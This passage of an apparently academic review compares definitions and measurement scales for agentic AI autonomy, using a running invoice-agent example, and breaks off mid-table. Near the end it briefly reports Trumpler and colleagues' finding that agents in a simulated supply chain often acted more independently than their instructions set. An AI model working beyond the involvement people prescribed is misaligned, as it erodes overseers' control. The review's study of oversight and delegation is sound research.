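Benthall and Clark object more fundamentally that autonomy is not what sets agentic AI apart. They argue that companies buying agentic AI are buying a way of delivering software. An AI product takes several connected steps inside a firm's business processes, much as "software as a service" delivers a program over the internet. Their counterexample is a robot that explores the deep sea alone and collects samples of unknown life. It would be highly autonomous and work in a very complex environment, but it would not be "agentic AI"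 in the sense that matters to business.

Benthall and Clark's definition fairly describes how companies use the term, but it has strange consequences. A coding agent that a hobbyist runs at home would not be agentic AI until a company installed the same program. The invoice workflow with the classifier would qualify because it takes several steps in a business process, although it can only follow branches that its designers wrote. Benthall and Clark also still rely on autonomy, since their abstract describes agentic AI as putting an application to work "autonomously". Their robot example supports the narrower claim that autonomy is not enough to make something agentic AI in the commercial sense.

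Their practical advice holds despite these problems. They argue that general tests of a language model cannot show that a system works in a particular company, because the model's training did not include that company's circumstances. The system's users have to validate it against their own goals. Once they specify those goals well, they may find that a smaller, simpler model is enough, just as a script is enough for most of the invoices.

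### Where autonomy comes in

Most of these definitions include autonomy. Wooldridge and Jennings, Maes, and Franklin and Graesser require it, so a system without it is not an agent. OpenAI's product definition also requires it through the word "independently", and Foster includes it among the four properties that agentic systems combine. The graded accounts treat autonomy as one of several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list it by name, as do Lassiter and Bent. Chan and colleagues describe it as less human mediation, Shavit and colleagues as independent execution, and Kapoor and colleagues as reduced supervision.

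Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent does not mention autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still call autonomy a key property of all the definitions they compare, and they include this one because it refers to acting. That reading is generous, since the definition covers every program with an input and an output.

"Autonomous" can also mean either that a system works without human involvement or that it chooses its own course of action, and the two are easy to confuse. A thermostat is autonomous only in the first sense, while an invoice agent that plans every step but waits for a clerk's approval each time is autonomous only in the second. Anthropic's definition requires only the second kind of autonomy, whereas the scales that grade supervision measure the first.

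Whether autonomy is the essence of an agentic system or one of its dimensions affects which benefits are attributed to autonomy. Suppose the company gives its invoice agent access to the mail archive and, in the same month, stops requiring a clerk to approve every payment. The agent now settles 60 of the 100 exceptions instead of 40. If "more agentic" means "more autonomous", the improvement looks like a gain from autonomy. If autonomy and efficacy are separate dimensions, access to the archive has increased the agent's efficacy, and only dropping the approval rule has increased its autonomy. The archive could account for all 20 additional cases. To find out, the company would have to bring back the clerk's approval and leave the archive open.

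## How information systems research defines agentic systems

The company could bring back the clerk's approval by withdrawing a permission, without changing the invoice agent's software. AI researchers would mostly describe this as a reduction in the system's independence. Researchers in information systems (IS), which studies how people and organisations use computer systems, are more interested in the permission itself, including what it covers and who is accountable for the result.

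Much of the discipline's older research explains how people use a program to reach their goals. In a typical study, researchers might ask why some clerks adopt a new accounting program while others keep using spreadsheets. In such a study, only the clerks act, and the program is a passive tool.

### A theory of delegation

Baird and Maruping (2021) questioned this premise in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*. They argue that theories of use do not allow for systems that can initiate action or accept rights and responsibilities. They call such systems "agentic IS artifacts" (in this field, an artifact is something people have made, such as a program). These systems can take responsibility for tasks with ambiguous requirements and seek the best outcome under uncertainty, and they are not always subordinate to the people who work with them. The chair invoice was this kind of task because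 the instruction was vague and four chairs were unaccounted for.

Baird and Maruping therefore replace the concept of use in earlier theories with delegation, which they define as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to another". The delegator hands these over and the proxy accepts them, and a person or a system can take either role. The basic unit of analysis is a pair of one human and one system, so researchers study what passes between them as well as what the system can do.

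Svensson and Keller (2024), in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, explain that in the theory both members of the pair have endowments, preferences and roles. Endowments are assets and capabilities, such as a clerk's memory of past disputes or a model's ability to process thousands of e-mails. A clerk's preferences might include saving time, while a language model acquires its preferences when developers train it on human feedback. The roles are delegator and proxy, and one party can hold both.

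The task and the situation also affect what people delegate. A task may require thought, digital action or physical action, and tasks vary in complexity and in how easily they can be split up. Situations differ in their incentives, their stability, and how well the two parties can observe and control what happens. The outcome can be success, partial progress or failure.

In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) draw partly on Baird and Maruping to describe a rough spectrum of system types. Passive systems act only on direct input, like a spreadsheet that adds up an invoice when a clerk enters the figures. Reactive systems respond to an event in a way their designers chose in advance, like the invoice script. More advanced systems anticipate a need and act unprompted, for example by reminding the warehouse about a receipt before the invoice arrives.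 Autonomous agents operate independently.

### Delegating the invoice exceptions

Three mechanisms connect the delegator and the proxy: appraisal, distribution and coordination. For example, the head of accounts might be deciding whether to delegate the 100 monthly exceptions to the agent.

She begins with appraisal, which means assessing the other party's endowments, often in comparison with one's own. She runs the agent on last year's exceptions and finds that it searches the mail archive better than her clerks do, but often misjudges which suppliers will take offence at a claim. Appraisals can also be emotional. If she remembers one glaring mistake and forgets 50 correct settlements, her distrust will affect what she hands over.

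Distribution is the transfer itself, which can be a simple handover or a negotiation and usually comes with rules. The head of accounts lets the agent write to suppliers, correct receipts and release payments of up to €5,000, but she keeps the right to change a supplier's bank details. In return for its new rights, the agent must settle each exception within a week or pass it on.

Coordination covers what happens afterwards, when either party may monitor progress or change the rules. The head of accounts sees in the log that the agent keeps claiming credits from a supplier whose second van always arrives a day after the first. She adds a rule that the agent must wait two days before claiming. She also uses what she has learned in her next appraisal, so she may later raise or lower the payment limit.

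Coordination takes time, which reduces the gain from delegating. In a hypothetical example, a clerk needs 20 minutes to settle an exception, so an agent that settles 60 a month saves 20 hours. If the head of accounts spends five minutes checking each one, the saving falls to 15 hours. Any estimate of what an agent saves should subtract the time people spend supervising it.

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) applies the theory to a problem for managers of such systems. AI performs unevenly on neighbouring steps of the same job, so good work on one step is weak evidence that a system should have authority over the next. Holmström wants companies to write a "delegation contract" for each process, an internal record of what the system may do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, and when someone must reapprove the arrangement. In his example of billing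 support, an AI system may send a standard reply about an invoice's status but needs human approval to waive a fee. Like Foster, he distinguishes what a system can do from what it is permitted to do.

### Can a system accept responsibility?

Baird and Maruping's claim that a system can accept responsibility sounds stranger than it needs to, because "responsibility" can mean either having a job to do or having to answer for it when it goes wrong. The invoice agent can clearly have the job of settling exceptions. But if it pays a forged invoice, the company bears the loss, and the auditors will want an explanation from the head of accounts.

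Svensson and Keller acknowledge this and note that people usually hold the human ultimately responsible. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* goes further and argues that responsibility belongs to those who delegate and design, because artificial systems lack the intentions and moral understanding that accountability requires. On that view, a company can transfer the work and the right to make certain decisions, but it keeps all the blame. This fits most of the framework, but "transfer of responsibilities" then describes delegation between two employees better than delegation from an employee to a program. Even a manager who delegates to an employee usually remains answerable to her own boss.

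There is still little evidence on how such delegation works. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. The students appraised the chatbots and handed tasks to them, but the interviews showed no cases of chatbots appraising students or handing tasks to them. The students also did most of the coordination, although the chatbots occasionally asked for clarification. The chatbots dated from about 2023 and had far less opportunity to act than current agents, so these findings may be out of date. The interviewer had also taught part of the course. The researchers analysed only statements that fitted the framework's own categories, so the study can illustrate the framework but could hardly have shown that it was wrong.

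In *To Delegate or Not to Delegate?* (2024), Strunk, Banh and colleagues found 26 articles on what influences the decision to delegate and called the research nascent. Experiments on delegation are also scarce. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on humans working with AI, only a small subset of which involved a structured transfer of decision authority.

### A typology with eight ladders

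Wissuchek and Zschech return to the properties of the system itself. They want a definition that doesn't depend on whether a machine has beliefs or intentions, so they judge systems by their observable behaviour. They combine two accounts from outside the discipline. Floridi and Sanders (2004) required interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) required that an agent be distinct from its environment, initiate action, and follow goals or norms. The combination has four conditions:

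- interactivity, meaning that the system affects its environment and the environment affects it
- autonomy, meaning that it works without direct external control
- adaptability, meaning that it learns from past interactions
- normativity, meaning that goals guide its behaviour

Wissuchek and Zschech then collected characteristics of agentic systems from 12 recent overview papers and condensed them into a typology with eight dimensions, each with four levels. Level 0 is non-agentic, level 1 is basic, level 2 is sophisticated, and level 3 is "general intelligence", which they call speculative. The last column of the table below shows the grades for the agent that settled the chair invoice, based on the wording of the levels.

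| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge scope | Narrow | General | Draws on external sources | Explores to find new knowledge | 2 |
| Perception | None | One type of input | Several types | Intuitive, human-like | 2 |
| Reasoning | Immediate output | Breaks tasks down | Revises its own plans | Models other minds | 2 |
| Interactivity | Passive | Uses tools | Builds tools | Engages freely with an open environment | 1 |
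| Operation | On demand | In sessions | Continuous | Organises itself | 1 |
| Contextualisation | None | Current situation | Remembers past situations | Holistic | 1 |
| Self-improvement | Static | Small adjustments | Learns from experience | Rewrites itself | 1 |
| Normative alignment | Unaware of norms | Follows explicit rules | Applies norms in context | Aligned with human values | 1 |

To simplify the typology, they group the dimensions into two sets. Knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and normative alignment make up "cognitive agency", while perception, interactivity, operation and contextualisation make up "environmental agency". A system that scores at least six points in a set counts as high in that kind of agency. The invoice agent scores six for cognitive agency and five for environmental agency, which makes it a "research agent". This type is defined as reasoning well but being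 unable to act in its environment, although the invoice agent can send a supplier €5,000.

The misclassification arises because the eight dimensions do not distinguish what systems can do with their tools, or directly record whether a person has to approve their actions. A system that can only search an archive and one that can also make payments both "use tools", so each gets one point for interactivity. If the invoice agent remembered earlier invoices, it would gain a point for contextualisation and become a "complex agent", even if the company had just taken away its right to pay. Autonomy is one of the four conditions, but the closest dimension, operation, mainly records how continuously a system runs.

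### A check by an AI research tool

Wissuchek and Zschech tested a draft of the typology on 43 existing AI systems. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports with citations, for much of the work. They instructed it to find systems that met at least one of the four conditions, grade them on every dimension, criticise the typology and propose a better version. It then repeated the process three times. The researchers checked its reasoning and references for errors but acknowledge that they could not verify every citation.

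The only notable change to the structure was that Deep Research added normative alignment, the dimension that covers ethical and procedural rules. Wissuchek and Zschech take this stability as a sign that the draft was already sound. That conclusion is too strong, because the same tool chose the systems, graded them and judged how well the grading had worked. A better test would have several people grade the same systems independently and measure how often they agree. The check does show that someone can apply the typology to a wide range of systems with little change to its structure.

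The researchers themselves graded four more products as they stood in February 2025, and some of those grades are debatable. For example, they gave Deep Research a 0 for interactivity because it only retrieves and summarises material. But it searches the web to do so, and level 1 covers any system that can use external tools.

### Is more agency progress?

A scale that runs from "non-agentic" through "sophisticated" to "general intelligence" suggests that systems should move up it. The top level of normative alignment strengthens this impression. A system at level 3 on every dimension would be the most independent and would best respect human values, so the typology's most agentic system is well behaved by definition. In practice, a system could organise its own work and rewrite its own code while ignoring norms.

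Wissuchek and Zschech build their typology from an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for an extreme case that displays a feature in its purest form. They say explicitly that this does not mean a utopian ideal, and they do not argue that companies should want the typology's highest level. They suggest that companies use the typology to see whether a system's autonomy suits their objectives, and that researchers use it to study harms.

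The main problem is that the ladders mix capabilities that differ in how clearly they help. Better perception is almost always useful, since an agent that can read a scanned delivery note will make fewer mistakes. It is much less clear that an accounts department benefits from an agent that creates sub-agents and changes its own structure without being asked, as a level 3 system can under "operation". Adding the points together treats both as the same kind of gain. The typology includes no claim that more autonomy brings more benefit, but anyone who reads a high total as a mark of quality is assuming that it does.

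The discipline may be prone to this assumption. According to Melville and colleagues, a review of the information systems literature shows a narrow focus on the business benefits of technology and little attention to the role of humans. Kumar, Wei and Zhang (2026) give a more balanced account in *Agentic artificial intelligence as a new frontier in information systems*. They report that early deployments of agentic AI have brought efficiency and broader access but have also exposed tensions over labour displacement, transparency, governance and equity. Their "agentic AI tradeoff framework" sets out six strategic tensions, with research questions for each.

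Kumar and colleagues see these tensions as structural, meaning that they arise from how autonomous systems interact with an organisation's jobs, norms and rules. A better model would not necessarily remove them. If the invoice agent became good enough to settle 95 of the 100 exceptions, the company would save more of its clerks' time, but new clerks would get almost no practice on difficult cases, which are the ones the agent would still send them. The framework lists drawbacks that a point total leaves out, but it is a research agenda and does not measure their size, so a company cannot use it to decide how much autonomy to give an agent.

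### When the system delegates to people

A system can also delegate to a human. The invoice agent delegated a decision when it asked the department that ordered the chairs whether the substitutes were acceptable.

*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) studies this direction through a literature review and interviews. It cites Fügener and colleagues (2022), who found that humans and AI performed better together when the AI decided which tasks to pass to the human than when the human decided which to pass to the AI. People misjudged their own abilities and the difficulty of tasks, so they delegated the wrong ones. The paper also describes a breast-screening system that evaluated the mammograms it could classify with high confidence and referred the rest to a radiologist. The combination was more accurate than either the AI or a radiologist alone,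 and it reduced the radiologist's workload.

These results do not support full autonomy. In both, the AI had more control over who did what, but it carried out fewer of the tasks itself than a fully automatic system would, and part of the benefit came from handing cases over.

Guggenberger and colleagues analyse the arrangement with principal-agent theory, which economists developed for relationships such as that between a company's owners and its managers. An agent here is someone who acts for someone else, the principal. The principal often cannot tell beforehand whether the agent has the necessary skills (hidden information), and afterwards may be unable to see whether the agent is doing what was agreed (hidden action). The usual remedies include screening candidates, monitoring their work and tying rewards to results.

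When the system is the principal, it delegates work to a person. For example, the invoice agent might have a clerk judge whether a scratched desk is good enough to keep. The agent may lack information about whether the clerk has ever inspected furniture, or whether the clerk went to the warehouse to look at the desk or just guessed. Under the standard remedies, the software would screen and monitor the company's own staff. Guggenberger and colleagues conclude that delegation from AI to humans creates new tensions that the classical solutions don't fully resolve. It can also become unclear who controls the process and who is accountable for it.

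Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025), in *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, studied the ride-hailing company Uber, where many algorithms assign work to many people. They analysed patents and interviewed drivers and passengers. Their main finding is that the algorithms can delegate only by drawing on human input. In ride-hailing generally, a passenger must enter a destination before software can assign a trip, and a driver must be available to take it. Stelmaszak and colleagues call this arrangement "distributed delegation", in which groups of algorithms and humans jointly carry out the appraisal, distribution and coordination that Baird and Maruping described for a pair.

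They see this as a challenge to theories that attribute unprecedented autonomy to algorithms. It counts against the idea that such systems run on their own, but human input is different from human supervision. Uber's algorithms may need information from thousands of people even if none of them can approve or correct a particular decision. The evidence is also limited, because a patent describes what a company has invented, which may differ from what it runs, and drivers and passengers see the algorithms only from outside.

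The finding also applies to the invoices. The agent could settle the chair case because someone in the warehouse had recorded four items under an unfamiliar number, someone at the supplier had written a delivery note, and the ordering department had answered a message. A study of only the agent and the head of accounts would leave out most of the people whose work the agent relied on.

### How much people want to hand over

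Baird and Maruping's framework describes how people delegate, but not how much they want to. Two papers by Cristina Mihale-Wilson, both presented at the 2025 International Conference on Information Systems, study this question in everyday life. In *From Whether to How Much*, 272 participants considered 23 mundane scenarios and could choose how much to delegate instead of only accepting or refusing delegation. Across the scenarios, they chose partial delegation most often.

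*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* reports a study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted "soft paternalism", which generally means steering people towards what is supposed to be good for them while leaving them the choice. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, but did not always feel that such actions reduced their autonomy, so a fear of losing control can't fully explain their resistance.

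These studies measure what people prefer, which may differ from what would serve them best. Someone might turn down an assistant that would have saved them money. The middle option in a questionnaire also tends to attract people who are unsure, and a person deciding about their own household may choose differently from a manager with 100 unsettled invoices. Still, preferences affect how much benefit a system can bring, because people who dislike how it acts may switch it off or redo its work.

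A system's autonomy may also affect how much people later delegate to it. Nguyen and Nallaperuma (2026), in *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction*, propose that users whose sense of power grows when they work with an agent will trust it more, while users who feel their control is threatened will resist it. They have not yet tested this model. If it is right, a company that gives its invoice agent too much freedom at first could find that its clerks later refuse to delegate to it.

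### Rights and duties as part of the definition

In *Agentic AI*, Li, Reinhard and Leimeister (2026) compare definitions from several fields. The older research on software agents defines an agent by how it perceives and acts, while information systems (IS) research adds the rights and responsibilities that people delegate to it. The two fields also define "action" differently. Computer scientists mean an operation that changes the environment, while IS researchers mean a unit of delegated work that someone has to coordinate, monitor and sometimes reassign.

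Suppose two companies install the same invoice agent with the same model and tools. One lets it release payments, while the other only lets it draft them for a clerk. Anthropic's definition, which concerns how a system directs its own process, applies equally to both. A researcher following Baird and Maruping would describe two different delegations, with different rights for the system and different duties for the people around it. Some AI researchers are also beginning to focus on delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) draws on the history of human organisations to propose a framework for handing tasks to AI agents that includes clear roles, boundaries and trust.

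Delegation alone does not distinguish agentic systems from other software, though. A company that lets a script pay 900 invoices a month has also given it a task and the right to carry it out, and Baird and Maruping themselves say that delegation has always been central to how people interact with computer systems. In their theory, a system is agentic because it can handle ambiguous requirements and uncertainty, which is a property of the system, much like those AI researchers list. The delegation relationship adds information that these properties leave out. If the head of accounts raises the payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000, the agent's model, tools and goal do not change, but a single wrong payment can now cost the company ten times as much.

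## Levels and measures of autonomy

A higher payment limit gives the invoice agent more authority. Whether it also makes the agent more autonomous depends on how one measures autonomy. Researchers have been proposing scales for almost fifty years.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known early scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its table of ten levels ran to three pages, and later papers usually shorten it to a list like the one below. The last column applies each level to the chair invoice.

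| Level | What the computer does | The chair invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk finds the cause and decides what to pay |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The clerk sees every possible response to a mismatch |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The clerk sees "pay in full" and "claim a credit" |
| 4 | Recommends one | The clerk sees "pay in full" and makes the payment |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The clerk clicks "approve" and the system pays |
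| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | The system pays at 5 p.m. unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The system pays and e-mails the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The system pays, and the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | The system pays and reports only what it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The system pays and accepts no input from the clerk |

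The levels are ranked in one order but differ in several respects. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows down the choice, levels 5 and 6 in whether a person has to agree, and levels 7 to 9 in what people learn afterwards. A system that gives the clerk until 5 p.m. to object and then never reports what it paid is therefore hard to assign to a level. The list also starts once there are options to choose from, so it leaves out the search for the delivery note, which was most of the work.

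Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic. The invoice agent has a different position on each:

- **Gathering information** is almost fully automatic. The agent retrieves the three documents and finds the delivery note without help.
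- **Analysing it** is automatic too. The agent works out that four chairs of the successor model explain the gap between 96 and 100.
- **Choosing** is shared. The ordering department decided that the substitutes were acceptable, and the agent then decided to pay in full.
- **Acting** is automatic up to €5,000, and a person has to release anything larger.

If the head of accounts allows the agent only to draft payments, the fourth stage becomes partly manual and the other three stay as they were. The agent would just look less autonomous on a single scale. Rating the four stages separately shows that the clerk who releases the payment still relies on the agent's search and analysis. If the agent has missed the delivery note and drafts a claim for €200, the clerk sees what looks like a sound case for a claim the company shouldn't make.

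Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each of four stages by its effects on human performance, since automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Their model covers automation in general and doesn't distinguish a script from an agent. For an invoice that passes every check, a payment script is fully automatic at all four stages, although it never makes a plan.

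### Grading by code and by driving levels

The newer scales are meant for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues adapted theirs from a proposal by Roucher and colleagues (2024), and grade a system by how much the model controls the program around it:

1. In a simple processor, the program prints the model's output, such as a summary of the invoice, and the output has no effect on what the program does next.
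2. In a router, the model chooses between paths that developers wrote. The invoice workflow with the classifier is a router.
3. In a tool call, the model chooses a function and its inputs, for example a search of the mail archive for a particular order number.
4. In a multi-step agent, the model also decides whether to continue and what to do next. The invoice agent belongs here.
5. In a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

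People control everything at the first level. At the fourth, people still determine which functions exist, but the system determines which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues consider the system to be in control at the fifth level.

Mitchell and colleagues explain that a higher level means less input from the user and less code from the developer. The two often go together, but they don't have to. As with Anthropic's definition, a rule that a clerk must approve every payment does not change the grade. The top level can also include harmless systems. If the invoice agent writes ten lines of code to add up a column and runs them in an isolated environment, its code pattern makes it fully autonomous, even if it has no access to the payment system. Elsewhere in their paper, Mitchell and colleagues avoid this result by reserving "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run code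 "beyond predefined constraints". Whether there are constraints, and whether they hold, matters much more than the code pattern.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for cars. At level 2 of the original, the car combines several automated functions but the driver must remain engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. At level 4 nobody needs to intervene under those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive under all conditions. The version for AI agents runs as follows:

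- A.0: the system acts only as its principal dictates.
- A.1: it performs a single automated task.
- A.2: it performs a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time.
- A.3: it performs most tasks independently and needs input for critical decisions.
- A.4: it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances.
- A.5: it performs all tasks without oversight.

This works well for cars, because everyone knows roughly what driving involves and an operator can define the conditions, such as one city in good weather. It is much less clear what "all tasks" means in an accounts department. The invoice agent fits A.3, since it does most of the work and leaves critical decisions to people. The payment script arguably fits A.4, because it handles every task by itself when an invoice passes the checks. The script outranks the agent only because its designers restricted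 it to easy cases. A similar restriction may help explain why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's car a higher grade for autonomy than Claude with tools.

### Grading by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade a system by what its user still does. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". To illustrate this, they describe one agent handling the same research request at five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The chair invoice can go through the same five levels:

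| Level | The user's role | The chair invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help from the agent | A clerk investigates the mismatch and has the agent search the archive |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The clerk rings the warehouse while the agent searches, then edits the agent's letter to the supplier |
| 3 | Consultant: gives direction and preferences | The agent leads, and asks the clerk how the company treats substitute goods |
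| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | The agent decides to accept the substitutes and asks the clerk to confirm the payment |
| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent settles the invoice without the clerk |

Levels 3 and 4 differ subtly. A consultant (level 3) answers an open question and helps shape the decision, whereas an approver (level 4) accepts or rejects a decision the agent has already made. The two roles may take the same amount of time, and a clerk who approves 60 payments a month could easily spend longer on the agent than one who answers ten open questions. The scale therefore grades the kind of involvement and is little guide to the amount.

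Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. If a supervising agent approves every payment, the invoice agent is at level 4 even if no person sees the invoices. To find out how much human involvement remains, one has to follow the chain of users up to a person.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, while Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. If developers make a highly capable agent consult a clerk before each step, the agent still has the capacity to work alone, but its autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense is low. A mediocre agent can have high autonomy if its task is simple enough.

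### Autonomy, capability, action scope and authority

Much of the confusion about autonomy comes from mixing it up with three other properties of a system. Capability is how well the system performs a task. Action scope is what the system can perceive and affect through its tools, data and permissions. Authority is which decisions the system is allowed to make.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability and from agency, their term for the scope of an agent's actions. Their example of an agent with little agency but high autonomy is one that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice.

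Each of the four can change on its own in the invoice agent:

- **Capability.** The company installs a better language model, and the agent makes half as many mistakes. It has the same tools and permissions, and still consults the clerks at the same points.
- **Action scope.** The IT department moves the agent to a user account that can edit suppliers' bank details. The head of accounts still reserves those changes for herself and the agent makes none. It has gained an ability that it has no permission to use.
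- **Authority.** The head of accounts lets the agent decide on payments of up to €50,000 instead of €5,000. Its account could already release such sums, and it goes on seeking a clerk's advice about the larger ones. The final decision is now the agent's, but it doesn't decide any more independently than before.
- **Autonomy.** The company deletes an instruction to discuss each plan with a clerk before starting. The agent makes the same kinds of decision with the same model and tools, but without the conversation.

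A company often changes several of these at once. If the payment software enforces the €5,000 limit, raising the limit widens the agent's action scope as well as its authority. A more capable model may also ask for help less often, which raises its autonomy in Trumpler's sense even without a redesign.

Safin and Balta (2026) give action scope its own scale in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. At level 1, a system can only reason about text it is given. At level 2, it can use safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form, and at level 3 it can read outside sources but not change them. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The invoice agent is at level 4 if it only drafts payments and at level 5 if it releases them.

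Safin and Balta point out that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. A clerk's approval therefore doesn't move a payment down this scale. If the company sends €5,000 to the wrong account, the money is equally hard to recover whether the agent or the clerk made the decision.

Safin and Balta also argue that designers can't choose autonomy and action scope independently in practice. The fewer chances people have to correct an agent, the narrower its scope must be for the model to handle it reliably. For example, a system that can't alter official records might be allowed to scan new legislation around the clock and post briefings for officials. A system that can update those records might need an official to trigger each step. This is compatible with Feng's position, since two properties can be separate by definition and still constrain each other in a good design.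 Safin and Balta draw the trade-off as a set of curves, each connecting equally workable combinations of autonomy and scope. The curves are a sketch with no formal relationship behind them, so a company can't use them to calculate how much scope to remove when it stops approving an agent's payments.

### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates as one use for their levels. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An independent body, such as a government agency, non-profit or company, would issue it to the developer.

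To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. In the autonomy case, the developer would argue that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifying body would test this claim privately, then either issue the certificate or request a new version of the agent or the case. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to another environment, it would have to renew the certificate. For example, an invoice agent with a level 4 certificate would have to go through the procedure again after gaining access to suppliers' bank details, although a minor change might get a faster review.

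Other developers could read an agent's certificate before connecting their own agents to it. Feng and colleagues note that a group made up entirely of level 1 agents would make no progress, because all of them would be waiting for an operator. They also expect certificates to improve risk assessment. A company's safety rules might treat an agent that earns money on its own as more dangerous than one that can't do so without a person's approval, even though the risks are much the same if the approval is a single click.

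All this requires a way to measure an agent's level, and Feng and colleagues suggest "assisted evaluation". Testers set a required success rate and first let the agent work alone. If it falls short, they repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on down the levels. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the required rate. METR, a non-profit that Feng and colleagues name as a possible issuer, already publishes "time horizons" for AI models, but these measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, which reflects capability rather than autonomy.

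If an agent must settle 90 out of 100 invoice exceptions, and it settles 60 alone, 75 with approvals and 92 with advice, it is at level 3. If the required rate were 60, it would be at level 5. A better model that settled 91 alone would reach level 5 even at the required rate of 90, and even if the company still made it consult a clerk about every case. The test mostly measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, and Feng and colleagues wanted to keep capability separate from autonomy.

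Assisted evaluation is also the wrong test for a certificate. It finds the least human involvement with which an agent succeeds, but a certificate has to guarantee that the agent won't act with less involvement than its level requires. An agent that needs advice to do well may go ahead without asking and, for example, pay the wrong amount. The certifying body would have to check separately whether the agent stops and asks when it should.

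### A score from logged tasks

Trumpler and colleagues measure what an agent does while running. They object that existing scales have only a few discrete classes, depend on the judgement of whoever applies them, and can't track changes over a system's life. Their alternative, the Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment, uses a log of the agent's tasks and of three kinds of interaction with people or other systems. In delegation, someone hands the agent a task. In consultation, the agent requests information, preferences or approval before continuing. In collaboration, both sides work on the same task together.

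The score combines two rates. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share that required consultation:

IR = N_I / N

CR = N_C / N

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

Here N is the total number of tasks, N_I the number the agent generated and N_C the number that required consultation. The autonomy score, AS, runs from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical business might put more weight on consultation.

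For the chair invoice, suppose the company sets two tasks, which are to compare the documents and to record the outcome. The agent adds six of its own: search the archive by order number, search it again by supplier and date, find out whether the substitutes are acceptable, correct the receipt, repeat the match, and release the payment. Only the question about the substitutes requires consultation. The initiative rate is 6/8 = 0.75 and the consultation rate is 1/8 = 0.125. With equal weights, the autonomy score is

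0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.81.

If a clerk also has to approve the corrected receipt and the payment, the consultation rate rises to 3/8 and the score falls to about 0.69. A company that logs these figures every month would notice if its agent gradually stopped consulting people.

The score counts every task equally, however, so consulting a person about a €5,000 payment lowers it no more than consulting one about a search term. It also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. If the agent had listed the second archive search as five small tasks, the score would have risen from 0.81 to 0.88 with no change in what people did. Collaboration doesn't count, so a clerk could work alongside the agent all afternoon without affecting the score. Trumpler and colleagues leave room to add collaboration later.

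The bigger problem is that the score combines two senses of "autonomous". Initiative means choosing a course of action, while a low consultation rate means working without others. A script that follows only its designers' steps and never consults anyone has a rate of 0 on both measures. An agent that generates all its own tasks and consults a clerk on each has a rate of 1 on both. With equal weights, the script and the agent each get a score of 0.5, although a company would need to supervise them very differently. Reporting the two rates separately would avoid this.

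Measuring agents' behaviour is still valuable because instructions don't reliably determine it. In a simulated supply chain, Trumpler and colleagues gave agents five sets of instructions, which ranged from leaving every decision to the user to working fully independently. The agents' autonomy scores ran from 0.33 to 0.97, but they averaged 0.83 and few were low. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may not fully control an agent's autonomy. They don't give the weights they used to calculate the scores, so the results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

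### What a single ladder hides

Critics often object that autonomy scales combine several dimensions into one. Grading three invoice systems on each scale can show how much this matters: the payment script on its 900 routine invoices, the agent with its €5,000 limit, and the same agent with a rule that a clerk must approve every step. Most of these grades depend on interpretation.

| Scale | Payment script | Invoice agent | Agent that needs approval for every step |
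|---|---|---|---|
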